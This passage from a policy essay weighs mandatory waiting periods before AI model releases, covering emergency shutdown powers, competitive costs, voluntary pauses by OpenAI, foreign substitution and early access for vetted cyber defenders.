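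How much delay is worthwhile before a release also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model afterward. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, so an emergency power to stop it works somewhat like a cancellation window. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the SAFE AI Act includes such a power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns too. Neither measure could recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so any protection has to come before such a model is released.

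The hardest problem is competitors who do not wait. Suppose two companies have similar models ready, and a month's head start would let either take $200 million of sales from the other. A company that waits alone loses that $200 million. If both wait, neither takes the other's sales, and each loses only the new business the model would have brought in that month, perhaps $30 million. A rule that binds both therefore costs each company much less than voluntarily waiting alone.

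AI companies' restraint has been voluntary so far. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, and used the time to find the cause and add two safeguards. So a leading company can pause for a week or two, but a pause lasting months would be a harder test of voluntary restraint. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to slow down and that top AI executives had signed a safety accord with President Trump. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

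A US law would solve only part of the problem, because it could require reviews of foreign models sold in the country but could not stop their developers from releasing them elsewhere. A user with bad intentions could then switch to an unreviewed model, the same kind of substitution that weakens waiting periods for guns. OpenAI says it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but its support does not bind its rivals.

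People may also rush to act before a new law takes effect, as Chinese couples did when they hurried to divorce in December 2020. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. Developers might use that time to release models before the rules began. The emergency power would start almost immediately, so the government could stop the most dangerous of those releases if it recognised them in time.

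Finally, a delay can block efforts to prevent harm. An agent that detects a break-in at 3 a.m. may need to disconnect a server before anyone is awake to approve it. As with faulty code on a blockchain, the solution is to let the agent take reversible emergency steps immediately, such as disconnecting the server, and delay irreversible ones, such as wiping it. Even a reversible step can cause harm if the server runs a hospital's records, so the permitted steps have to depend on where the agent is used.

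The same objection applies to releases. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives cyber defenders a temporary advantage, a "defender's window", and that they need advanced models quickly. OpenAI profits when more people use its models, but the argument does not depend on its motives. Giving defenders a model quickly does not require releasing it to everyone. The company already gives vetted defenders access to stronger cyber abilities than it offers the public, and a law could give them access on the first day of a review while everyone else waited. Someone would have to do the vetting, and a small hospital with no security team might be among the last to be approved.
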